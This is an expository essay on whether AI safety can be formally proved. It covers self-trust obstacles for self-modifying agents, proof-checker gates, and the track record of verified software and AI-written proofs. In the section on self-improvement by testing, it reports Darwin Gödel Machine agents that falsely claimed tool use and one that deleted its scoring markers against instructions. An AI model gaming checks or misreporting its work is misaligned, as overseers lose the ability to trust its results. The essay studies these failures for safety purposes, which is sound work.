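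Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that making AIs finite and certain to halt only moves the problem. His static argument concerns an AI that does not change itself. For unlimited inputs, he relies on Rice's theorem and on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that some true statements about programs have no proof in a given formal system. For finite machines, he uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list exactly the sentences of first-order logic, a standard formal language, that are true in every finite structure.

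Gumbau Mezquita treats possible hardware configurations as finite structures and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. He concedes that an exhaustive search can settle the question for a single fixed structure, but argues that the hardest cases would take too long in practice, so no verifier can be sound, complete and fast all at once.

This rules out a single algorithm that gets every specification right, but a particular specification may still be provable for every finite system. The lock-order proof does this for any finite number of processes and locks. A verifier can also be sound and fast if it gives up completeness, as the Linux verifier does. Gumbau Mezquita replies that an AI that modifies itself could turn into any of these configurations, but whether a proof still holds after such changes is a separate question.

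### Proving safety without proving power or complexity

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, tried in 2006 to show that nobody could prove a powerful AI to be Friendly. According to the blog Nintil, Legg thought he had a sketch of a proof, but it turned out not to be solid. A commenter there reconstructs the main idea as follows: proving that an AI is both powerful and safe requires proving that it is powerful, and results related to Gödel's theorem prevent this.

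The commenter also identifies the gap, which is that people could prove the AI is safe if it is powerful, without proving that it is powerful. Often they would not even need that condition, because a program with no way to perform BAD is safe however intelligent it is.

Legg's *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) proves a related theorem. It shows that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits the mathematical analysis of prediction algorithms once they pass a moderate level of complexity, which makes it hard to discover very powerful predictors by proving that they work. If a predictor is found some other way, this result does not rule out a proof that it never writes outside its own memory.

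*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) makes a similar mistake. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits. Hasan encodes each instance of an AI's behavior as a string x containing the input, the output and the policy the AI must follow, and uses P(x) to mean that the output complies with the policy.

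He proves that for any sound formal system there is a limit beyond which it cannot prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n

Suppose a formal system could prove, for arbitrarily large n, that some specific string x has a complexity of at least n bits. A short program could then search through the system's proofs until it found one for a given n, and print that x. The program needs only a fixed amount of code and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, or about 20 bits for n = 1,000,000. If n is large enough, the program is shorter than n bits, so x has a complexity below n and the statement that the system proved is false.

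This is a version of a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, and it is correct. But the difficulty comes entirely from the claim that K(x) > n, and the argument would work without P(x). Hasan then concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given level of complexity. This does not follow, because a verifier does not need to prove anything about K(x) to establish P(x).

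A counterexample is the policy P(x) that x begins with 0. Half the strings of any length comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful, and many of them have very high complexity. A verifier can still certify every one by reading its first bit. If a policy limits a car to 50 kilometres an hour, a verifier can likewise compare the chosen speed with 50, even if the input includes a million random bits from a camera. For some policies, such as "this program never performs BAD", no verifier can certify every compliant case, but this is because of the halting problem, not the complexity of the individual cases.

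Hasan recommends that an AI attach a proof of compliance to each output, so that the recipient only has to check the proof. But he defines verification as the existence of such a proof in a fixed formal system, so if his corollary were true of the speed limit, some legal speeds would have no proof for the AI to attach. In fact, a one-line comparison with the limit proves that each legal speed is legal.

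## Whether a proof survives when the AI changes itself

A guarantee that an AI will never be unfriendly has to cover every later version of its code and every successor it builds. Yudkowsky wanted friendliness to be an invariant that each rewrite preserves, so someone, probably the AI itself, has to prove that each new version is still friendly before it runs.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites itself only when it has a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile. It begins with two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function u that measures expected future success. The search looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

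u(run the rewrite now) > u(leave the program as it is)

When it finds one, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the part that searches for proofs.

A program left unchanged keeps searching for better rewrites, so the right-hand side allows for those it might find later. A proof of the inequality therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting. The utility function covers the machine's remaining lifetime, so the proof also accounts for any rewrites that follow from this one. The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to make the change, whatever the exact benefit.

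The design guarantees higher utility, which doesn't make it safe. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular bits are both 1, and only outside inputs can change those bits. A machine with no other source of reward would pursue those inputs as single-mindedly as the AIXI in Yudkowsky's example. To use the design for safety, a designer would have to require a proof that the new version preserves some invariant, instead of a proof of the inequality.

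Schmidhuber accepted that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time or memory. This did not worry him, since people could not do much with such improvements either.

### Löb's theorem and the self-trust obstacle

Suppose version 0 of an AI takes an action only if it finds a proof that the action is safe. The proof must be in a theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Version 0 is considering whether to install version 1, which searches for proofs faster but follows the same rule. It might reason as follows:

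- Version 1 will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe.
- If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
- So everything version 1 does will be safe.

Version 0 can establish the opening claim by reading version 1's code. The middle claim is the difficulty. Write Prov(φ) for "T proves φ". The middle claim then has the form

Prov(φ) → φ

and this section will call it *self-trust*. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem about any theory T that includes basic arithmetic:

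if T proves Prov(φ) → φ, then T proves φ.

So T can prove self-trust for "b is safe" only if it already proves that b is safe. If the AI could prove self-trust for every action, it could prove every action safe, including launching a missile.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which implies that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves Prov(φ) → φ but does not prove φ, and let T′ be T with "not φ" added as an axiom. T′ is consistent, because "not φ" could contradict T only if T proved φ. Since T′ proves "not φ" and Prov(φ) → φ, it proves that T does not prove φ. But this amounts to proving that T′ is consistent, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem. So T must prove φ.

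Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied this problem using agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The problem became known as the *Löbian obstacle*. People who believe that T's theorems are true can conclude that version 0 is safe, but version 0 cannot use the same argument about version 1, even if version 1 is an exact copy. The problem also applies to real, finite computers, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for reasoners with limited memory and speed.

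*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) argues that the Gödel machine faces the obstacle too. The machine cannot prove that another Gödel machine using the same theory is consistent. It also has trouble proving that a rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is, because it cannot rule out that its theory is inconsistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could prove anything, and might by luck "prove" that it should take the best possible action, in which case a rewrite would do no better.

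### Weaker theories and endless postponement

One way around the obstacle is for each version to use a weaker theory than the one before. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ consist of Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An AI that uses T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, this AI can rewrite itself only seven times. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand rewrites, but each version would still have weaker mathematics than its predecessor, even though the rewrites are meant to improve the AI.

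Simply giving the AI an axiom of self-trust makes its theory inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an AI whose only goal is that a certain button is pressed at some time. It can press the button now or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step. It reasons that waiting is fine because its later self will either press the button or find a proof that the button will be pressed anyway. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button. They call this the *procrastination paradox*. An AI limited to ZFC cannot complete the argument for waiting, so it presses the button. Any solution to the Löbian obstacle has to avoid this paradox.

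Pressing the button eventually is a liveness property. A pure prohibition is different, because an AI that postpones everything does not break it. For prohibitions, Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements, and in which each Tₙ can prove

if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ

for every φ of the form "at every time t, ψ(t)", where a program can check ψ(t) for any given t. In a world that a computer could simulate, "up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world" is such a condition. The numbering now goes up instead of down, so the AI never runs out of theories and can go on rewriting itself indefinitely.

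This is progress towards proving that an AI will never be unfriendly, though the result holds only inside the model. The AI still cannot keep the same theory from one version to the next, and its trust extends only to statements of this form. Fallenstein and Soares adapted the method to an AI that maximises a sum of rewards, provided that later rewards count for less and less. They still considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

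### Reasoning about a smarter successor

Just as Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, an AI cannot predict every action of a more intelligent successor, so it must rely on general facts about how the successor makes decisions. Fallenstein and Soares named this kind of reasoning *Vingean reflection*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in a report that MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises. They doubted that real AIs would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but studied proofs because they were the best available model of abstract reasoning, and hoped the results would carry over to more realistic methods.

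Probability offers another approach. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky introduced a method by the researcher Paul Christiano in which a system P gives probabilities to statements, including statements about P. It follows the rule that

if a < P(φ) < b, then P assigns probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b".

The system can determine its own probabilities to any desired precision but never exactly, and this small uncertainty prevents contradictions. Consider the statement G, "P gives G a probability below 0.5". If P(G) were below 0.5, the rule would make P assign G a probability of 1. If P(G) were above 0.5, the rule would make P assign G a probability of 0. The only consistent value is exactly 0.5, because P then cannot determine whether P(G) is below 0.5.

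The method allows a kind of self-trust that ordinary logic forbids, but Fallenstein and Soares report that it suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. The proof that the probabilities exist also gave no way to compute them.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a computable method that treats probabilities as betting prices. It adjusts them so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Over time, its current probabilities come to agree with its later ones in roughly this sense: given that it will later assign a statement a probability of at least 90 per cent, it assigns the statement about 90 per cent or more now. But these guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and the method is far too slow to use. It also covers only what an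 AI should believe, so it does not by itself determine which successors the AI should build.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent's properties "tile" if the agent has no motive to change them. Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses a complete plan for every situation in advance. For any plan that includes self-modification, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, both plans have the same utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is easy because a single calculation determines the whole plan, and no version of the agent has to trust a later one that has thought further.

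An agent that chooses one action at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a green and a red button twice, with no memory of its earlier choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it will choose red and lose any chance of the $10. Demski and colleagues prove a tiling result for such agents by assuming that problems like this do not arise. In effect, the agent trusts itself because they assume it believes its own decisions are good. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", and then try more detailed ones. They also say that such theorems have a long way to go before they can offer much practical advice.

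### Do people and ordinary programs need self-trust?

Critics of this research objected in 2013 and 2014 that people change their minds and habits without proving themselves consistent, and that engineers verify complicated software without running into Löb's theorem. An AI also chooses its own rewrites, so it could choose ones that are easy to analyse. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, include every transition between groups that the new code might cause, and check the resulting finite model. This would prove something about what the new code does without assuming that the new code's own proofs are true.

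Many improvements fit this description. An AI can replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one after proving that both always return the same list. Schmidhuber gives a similar case, in which a machine gets no reward during a long set-up phase, though it could get one each time it pressed a nearby lever. A short proof can show that the machine should stop the set-up and press the lever.

Defenders of the research agreed that this works when the AI can follow what the new code will do. But the new version might design another, and so on for a million versions, and the later ones might use principles that the earliest could not understand. Version 1 cannot examine the code of version 1,000,000, so it has to argue that each version will approve only safe successors, and that argument requires self-trust. The defenders also doubted that ordinary human reasoning was reliable enough. They imagined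 a person running as a computer program who made a billion small changes to their own mind. Unless that person used formal proofs, the defenders expected them either to end up with different values or to stop long before the end.

The critics wanted a concrete example of a system that got stuck, but the defenders had only toy models, because nobody could write down a real self-improving AI. The obstacle is real for an AI that must itself prove that all its descendants will be safe, but a designer can require less than that.

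Suppose a fixed proof checker, outside the AI's control, has to approve every action and every rewrite. Each new version must come with a proof that it can act only through the checker. That proof is about the new version's code and does not require the checker's theory, T, to show that its own theorems are true. People who believe that T's theorems are true, which T itself cannot prove, can then conclude that every version is safe. The AI cannot switch to a stronger theory, because T cannot show that the stronger theory's theorems are true. This restriction may matter little, because proofs about ordinary software rarely need anything stronger than ZFC. But the checker must also cover any separate AI that the system builds on another computer, or the system could avoid the rule without rewriting itself.

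### The dynamic theorem

Gumbau Mezquita argues that self-modification makes lasting guarantees impossible for any general AI. He represents self-modification as a computable rule Φ that takes a program x and returns its next version, Φ(x). Let P be the safety property. He assumes that

- the effect of Φ depends only on what x computes,
- a program that never answers lacks P, and still lacks it after a rewrite, and
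- Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe.

His dynamic theorem states that no procedure can determine, for every x, whether

x has P ⇔ Φ(x) has P

This follows from Rice's theorem, because under these assumptions the condition is itself a non-trivial property of what x computes.

The theorem is correct, but Gumbau Mezquita draws two conclusions that do not follow from it. One is that no algorithm can predict whether a program known to be safe will still be safe after its next rewrite. In his own example, P means "answers every input" and Φ removes every answer except the one to input 0. No rewritten program has P, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right.

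He also concludes that a guarantee can last only if the system eventually stops changing what it computes, at which point he no longer considers it general. There is a counterexample. Suppose P means "answers every input, but never with 13", and Φ adds 2 to every answer. All his assumptions hold, since a program that never answers still never answers after a rewrite, and a program that always answers 11 is safe until a rewrite makes it answer 13. If the first program always answers 0, its successors always answer 2, then 4, then 6, and so on. The system never stops changing, yet the invariant "every answer is even" proves that every version is safe.

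The same example shows that his argument is partly right. A safe program remains safe after this rewrite if and only if it never answers 11, and no procedure can determine, for every safe program, whether it ever does. So no general method can predict the effects of arbitrary self-modification. But a designer who chooses the starting program and the permitted rewrites does not need a general method.

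A gate makes the choice explicit. Let V be a sound proof checker, and set

- next version = the proposed version, if V accepts a proof that it is safe,
- next version = the current version, otherwise.

If the initial version is safe and a sound checker must certify each rewrite before it runs, every later version is safe too. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem need not apply when designers restrict Φ to a small set of permitted changes. He argues that requiring a proof with every rewrite doesn't solve the problem, because nothing guarantees in general that each new certification is correct. But a sound checker never certifies an unsafe program. Like the gatekeepers for ordinary programs, it will reject some safe rewrites, so the AI loses some improvements. The AI must also wait for each check to finish because, as he points out, a new version that starts work early runs without a certificate.

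He makes the related argument that an adequate supervisor of a general AI would have to be a general AI too, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This problem arises when the supervisor must work out for itself how the AI will behave, but a proof checker can be much simpler than the AI because it only has to follow the steps of a proof that the AI provides.

### Self-improvement by testing

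Developers of working self-improving systems have mostly replaced proof with testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites its own code but does not require proof that each change is beneficial, because for most changes such a proof is impossible in practice. It keeps a collection of coding agents, picks one, has it modify its own code, and tests the result on programming tasks. Working versions join the collection and can produce others. The system raised its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, from 20 to 50 per cent, while the language model behind the agents stayed the same. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, which Schmidhuber and colleagues published later that year, also takes account of how well an agent's descendants perform, since a high-scoring agent does not always produce good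 descendants.

These systems can use improvements that a Gödel machine would have to ignore, but a good test score guarantees little about behaviour outside the tests. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a sequence of programs in which version t answers inputs 0 to t correctly and every later input wrongly. If the testers add one input at each stage, every version gets a perfect score but is wrong on the next input. He does not suggest this is likely to happen by accident, but a system that selects for high scores can come to exploit weaknesses in its tests.

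Zhang and colleagues saw this happen after some of their agents falsely reported having used tools. They had the system try to correct the problem and scored the results by looking for markers in the agents' logs. One version got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. A gate could have blocked that change without any definition of honesty by rejecting every version that altered the marker code.

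## How proved software has fared, and what AI-written proofs change

A gate that admits only proved programs is useful only if people can write proofs about software of a realistic size and the software then behaves as the proofs imply. Both can now be judged from a long enough record with ordinary software, such as an operating-system kernel and a compiler, whose makers could at least agree on what it should do.

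### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that controls the processor and memory and keeps other programs apart. Its developers finished proving its C code correct in 2009. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, a page by the research group responsible, the kernel then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the proof covered 7,500 lines of the C. The proof ran to 200,000 lines, about 27 for every line of code it covered. People wrote it by hand and the proof assistant Isabelle checked it. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including research and new tools. Writing the kernel itself took little more than two.

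The main theorem is that the C code does only what the specification allows. In terms of runs,

Runs(C code) ⊆ Runs(specification)

If somebody then proves that every run of the specification has some property P, every run of the C code has it too. This saves work, because the specification is shorter and simpler than the code. The seL4 project has since also proved, though not for every type of processor, that the machine code matches the C. It has proved, with the same limit, that in a correctly configured system no application can change another's data, interfere with its resources or learn its information without permission.

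The developers needed more than 150 invariants, and finding them took 80 per cent of the effort in the larger of the proof's two stages. One new feature altered less than 5 per cent of the code, but it broke so many invariants that proving the kernel correct again took about a person-year. At that rate, nobody could have supplied a proof for each version of a program that rewrites itself every day.

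Trustworthy Systems counts 160 bugs found in the C code. Testing and student projects exposed 16 before the proof of that code had properly begun, and the proof exposed the other 144. Many were simple typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defects in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since then, while people found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. A functional-correctness defect is a departure from the specification, which is exactly what the theorem excludes, so the record is good evidence that Isabelle checked the proof properly and that the proof's assumptions mostly held. It is weaker evidence that the specification describes what users want, and the developers still test the verified code partly to find out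 whether it does.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. The hardware must work as described. Some 340 lines of assembly code (for ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the model, and leaves out an attacker who learns something by timing how long operations take. Devices that can write directly to memory, such as some network cards, must not overwrite the kernel. An AI confined by seL4 but given direct control of such a device would be outside the theorem.

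### Bugs around the proof

CompCert is a compiler that translates C programs into machine code, and most of it comes with a proof that the translation preserves their meaning. Around 2011, researchers tested it and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and looked for differences in the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers.

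CompCert also had bugs, including six that made it produce wrong machine code. All six were in the front end, which reads the C source and which the proof did not cover. One caused a compiled program to evaluate a comparison with −1 as false when it was true. Two further bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. As a result, CompCert could produce an instruction that did not exist, though the next tool in the chain rejected it. The testers found no bugs in the proved middle part of the compiler after about six years of processor time, while every other compiler had bugs in that part. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to more of the front end.

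Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in systems that run on several computers at once. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), they spent more than eight months examining three such systems (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar) and found 16 bugs.

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The layer connecting proved code to the network and disk | 11 | A specially written request makes the server carry out a second, hidden command |
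| The verification tools | 3 | The tool reports success for an incorrect program |
| The specification | 2 | The guarantee allows the server to carry out one request twice |
| The proved protocols | 0 | |

Chapar's proof covered networks that deliver each message once, but the database's programmers had used a kind of connection that sometimes delivers a message twice. In one resulting bug, a client stores "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request". Another client reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second key. The network then delivers the first client's "NA" message again, and a server applies it, which restores "NA". A third client can now see a reply to a request that appears never to have been made.

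The connecting layers, tools and specifications at fault were usually only a few hundred lines long. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for these parts alone, which detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They caution that three research prototypes are a small sample. Still, they had looked specifically for errors in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right, and they found many in the unverified systems they used for comparison.

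Proved software is also in commercial use. A Lean (2026) presentation describes SampCert, which adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can work out an individual's data from them. Amazon uses SampCert in a data-sharing service. Its proof is more than 12,000 lines of Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. SampCert is more than twice as fast as a standard unverified library on one of its main tasks, so proving a program doesn't have to make it slow. Its users must still trust the tool that turns the proved Lean code into the program Amazon runs.

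### What "provably secure" has meant in cryptography

Cryptographers have the most practice at proving that an intelligent opponent cannot do something. In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption scheme with a public number n, the product of two large secret primes. To encrypt a message x, the sender computes x² and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. Rabin proved that anyone who can reliably reverse this can also find the two primes. Factoring large numbers appeared to be very hard, so the scheme counted as provably secure.

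The proof concerned an attacker who only sees encrypted messages. An attacker who can get messages of their own choosing decrypted can break the scheme easily. Suppose n = 77. The attacker picks x = 9, squares it to get 81, and sends the remainder after dividing by 77, which is 4, to be decrypted. The number 4 has four square roots here (2, 9, 68 and 75), and whoever decrypts it can't tell which one the attacker started from. If the answer is 2, the attacker subtracts it from 9 and gets 7, one of the secret primes. With a random choice of x, this works about half the time. Rabin had proved that any machine for reversing the encryption could also be used to factor n, and the attack uses the same calculation, with the person who decrypts the attacker's messages in place of the machine.

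A security proof can also be wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva, Gentry and colleagues published a paper on ordered multisignatures, which let several parties, such as the routers along a network path, sign a message in turn. The paper also presented a related scheme with a proof of its security, but two years later Hwang, Lee and Yung showed how to forge signatures in that scheme. The security proof relied on a new assumption that a certain problem was hard to solve, and the paper's proof supporting that assumption contained a mistake.

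Almost all such theorems assume that some mathematical problem is hard. In 2022 this assumption proved false for SIKE, a candidate for the US government's new standards for encryption that quantum computers cannot break. *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, by Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, showed how to solve the problem SIKE relied on. Their program found the secret key for SIKEp434, the smallest version, in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. If somebody discovered a fast way to factor large numbers, Rabin's theorem would still be true, but his scheme would no longer be secure. A proof that an AI cannot get past an encrypted link depends on the same kind of assumption, and the AI might be the one to discover that the assumption is false.

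### Which of the old objections survive

Critics predicted some of these failures long before much proved software existed. In "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians are convinced by a proof because colleagues read it, explain it to each other, simplify it and use it in their own work, not because it is formally perfect. Most mistakes are found in this process. The three critics thought nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and dull, so those proofs would deserve little trust.

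Proof checkers have answered most of this. No committee of mathematicians would read 200,000 lines of proof about a kernel, but Isabelle checks every one. People still need to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, since a checker cannot verify that they are the right ones. De Millo and colleagues also made this point. What people want from a program begins as an informal idea, so the step to a formal specification has to be informal too, and no later tool has changed that.

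The philosopher James Fetzer argued in "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988) that people can prove theorems about an abstract machine but not about a physical one, whose behaviour they can discover only by observation. Franklin later made the same objection to provably friendly AI. It is correct, and the seL4 project accepts it. How much it matters depends on the machine. Manufacturers test processors very thoroughly, and hardware faults explain none of the 16 bugs Fonseca and colleagues found.

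Brian Cantwell Smith's objection in "Limits of Correctness in Computers" (1985) is more serious for AI. He recalled that in 1960 an American early-warning system reported a Soviet missile attack when its radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon. Every component might have met its specification, since the mistake was in a model of the world that left out the moon. Smith argued that a proof connects a program to a specification, which describes a model, but that nothing in the proof connects the model to the world. Chapar's model of a network and CompCert's model of the PowerPC were small and covered well-documented technology, yet each left something out. A model of everything an AI might do to people could leave out far more.

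Toby Murray, who had worked on seL4's security proofs, and Paul van Oorschot gave a more sympathetic account in "Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects" (2018). The fine print is the list of conditions under which a theorem applies to a real system. The side effects are the benefits engineers get from writing a proof, regardless of the theorem's value, such as a simpler design and a better understanding of it. For example, seL4's developers found the 144 bugs while writing the proof. Engineers may gain less in these ways when an AI writes the proof for them.

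### How much AI can now prove

Muehlhauser's view that proof gives more confidence but not certainty fits this record well. For decades, proof also took too much work to be practical for almost any program, but that is changing quickly. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested whether language models could write a program and its proof together from a formal specification. It contains 12,504 specifications in three languages. In Dafny and Verus, the programmer adds conditions to the code and an automatic solver tries to prove them, while Lean usually requires a more explicit proof. Models solved 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean.

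On one set of 157 tasks, adding a description in ordinary language did not help the models. The share of tasks that at least one model solved fell from 87.3 to 86.6 per cent in Dafny and from 46.8 to 37.8 per cent in Verus. The models worked from the formal statement, so details found only in the description had little influence on whether they succeeded.

Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, has since improved on the Lean figure, using 423 of the same tasks. GPT-5 had solved 22.5 per cent of these in the original test, and under nearly the same conditions the newer GPT-5.4 did little better, with 24.6 per cent. Yao then let GPT-5.4 reason before answering, gave it a record of its earlier attempts and let it search Lean's mathematical library. With up to ten calls to the model per task, it solved 60.3 per cent, at a cost of roughly 15 cents a task.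 With 50 calls it solved 95.0 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from these aids and from repeated attempts guided by the checker's error messages, not from the newer model.

AI systems have more room to improve on harder tasks. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) translated 250 problems from programming competitions into Dafny. Their system, which repairs its own failed attempts, produced verified solutions to 75 per cent of the easy problems, 52 per cent of the medium ones and 28 per cent of the hard ones. It solved 56.4 per cent overall, compared with 11.6 per cent for GPT-5.5 in a single attempt.

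AI has also written very large proofs. Anthropic announced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, about 65 times as many as in the original seL4 proof. This is mathematics rather than software, but it makes length a much weaker reason to think that nobody will ever produce a proof.

### A compression program with a proof

Leonardo de Moura, in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes an experiment with a program that people already depend on. De Moura created Lean. One of his colleagues had Claude, a general-purpose AI model, rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in Lean and prove things about it with little human guidance. The main theorem is that, for any data d smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level,

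decompress(compress(d)) = d

The theorem covers every possible file below the limit, which testing could not do. But a compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would also satisfy it, because it does not require the compressed file to be smaller. It also covers only files that the program compressed itself, so it does not establish what happens when somebody sends a damaged or malicious one. The program also passed zlib's existing tests, which gave the developers other evidence that it was useful.

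In April 2026 the blogger kirancodes had another AI agent attack the Lean version (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). The agent ran the program more than 105 million times on deliberately strange inputs. kirancodes had removed the theorems so that the agent would not know the code had a proof and give up early. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two bugs elsewhere.

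One bug was in the part that reads the index of a ZIP archive, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file could be labelled as containing several exabytes of data, and the program would crash trying to make room for it. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses, so every proof about a running Lean program had depended on it. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. The computer's numbers only go up to 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if n had that value, the sum wrapped round to 23, and the program would try to read an enormous amount of data into a space of 23 bytes.

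A checked proof also depends on how its author used the checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that extracts part of a text. When asked for one character from an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty result, but its compiled version returned the whole text. The company's researchers used one version to prove that the result was empty and the other to prove it was not. Anything follows from a contradiction, so they "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean marked the proof as correct.

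The proof used an optional command that accepts the result of running compiled code, so it relied on the compiler as well as on Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each logical step. The kernel was not at fault. Lean lists this reliance as an extra axiom when a user checks what a proof depends on, and its developers fixed the mismatch within five days. Tegmark's plan relies on a checker short enough for people to trust, so its users would have to forbid commands like this one. Trail of Bits found the problem with the help of an AI model during a routine experiment, so a model with a reason to get a false proof accepted might find such problems too.

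### Programs that pass with almost nothing proved

Dafny can verify a program that gives wrong answers, so a report that it verified 99 per cent of an AI's programs does not show that 99 per cent of them are correct. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem. In Dafny, a programmer states what a piece of code must achieve in a *postcondition*, a statement that must be true when the code finishes. Without a postcondition, Dafny still checks, for example, that the code always finishes and never reads outside a list. It does not check whether the answer is right, because the programmer has not specified what a right answer is.

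Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a non-empty list of whole numbers. Let r be the result. A programmer could write any of these postconditions, and each would allow different programs:

- No postcondition. The program can return anything.
- r ≥ 0. The program can always return 0, even for the list 5, 3, 7.
- r is at least as large as every number in the list. The program can ignore signs and add up the whole list, which gives 15.
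- r is at least as large as every number in the list, and r is in the list. Only the largest number will do.

Dafny can verify a suitable program in all four cases, so a report that counts only verified programs would treat them alike. Vempaty and colleagues give an example of the second case, in which a condition named "MaxCorrect" accepts any number that is 0 or greater. The name makes the specification look complete to a reader who does not check the definition.

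To measure how often this happens, they reproduced a method Li and colleagues published in 2025, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and then converts it to Python. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 for ten solutions to each problem in three sets of programming problems.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that Dafny verified | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
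| Of those, solutions with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Of those, solutions whose postcondition uses a definition from the separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten verified solutions, or more, had no postcondition. They contained examples of correct answers, but Dafny assumes these hold during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues see this as a problem with how people summarise the results, not with the method, since the examples Li and colleagues gave the model had no postconditions either.

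A postcondition can be complete without using any definition from the specification, so the 1.9 per cent in the bottom row does not mean that the other 98.1 per cent of proofs were worthless. The model also usually wrote a correct program. On HumanEval, 92.6 per cent of all solutions passed the basic tests. But the proofs added almost no reason to believe that the programs were correct.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which rejects any component whose postcondition does not refer to the specification. A component therefore cannot omit its postcondition, but the specification can still be too weak. They converted the verified programs to the programming language Rust and ran tests that the system had not been given. On one set of problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs failed (11.5 per cent), and on another, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.8 per cent). Some failures may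 have come from errors in the conversion or the tests, so these figures are an upper estimate of how many failing programs had a bad specification.

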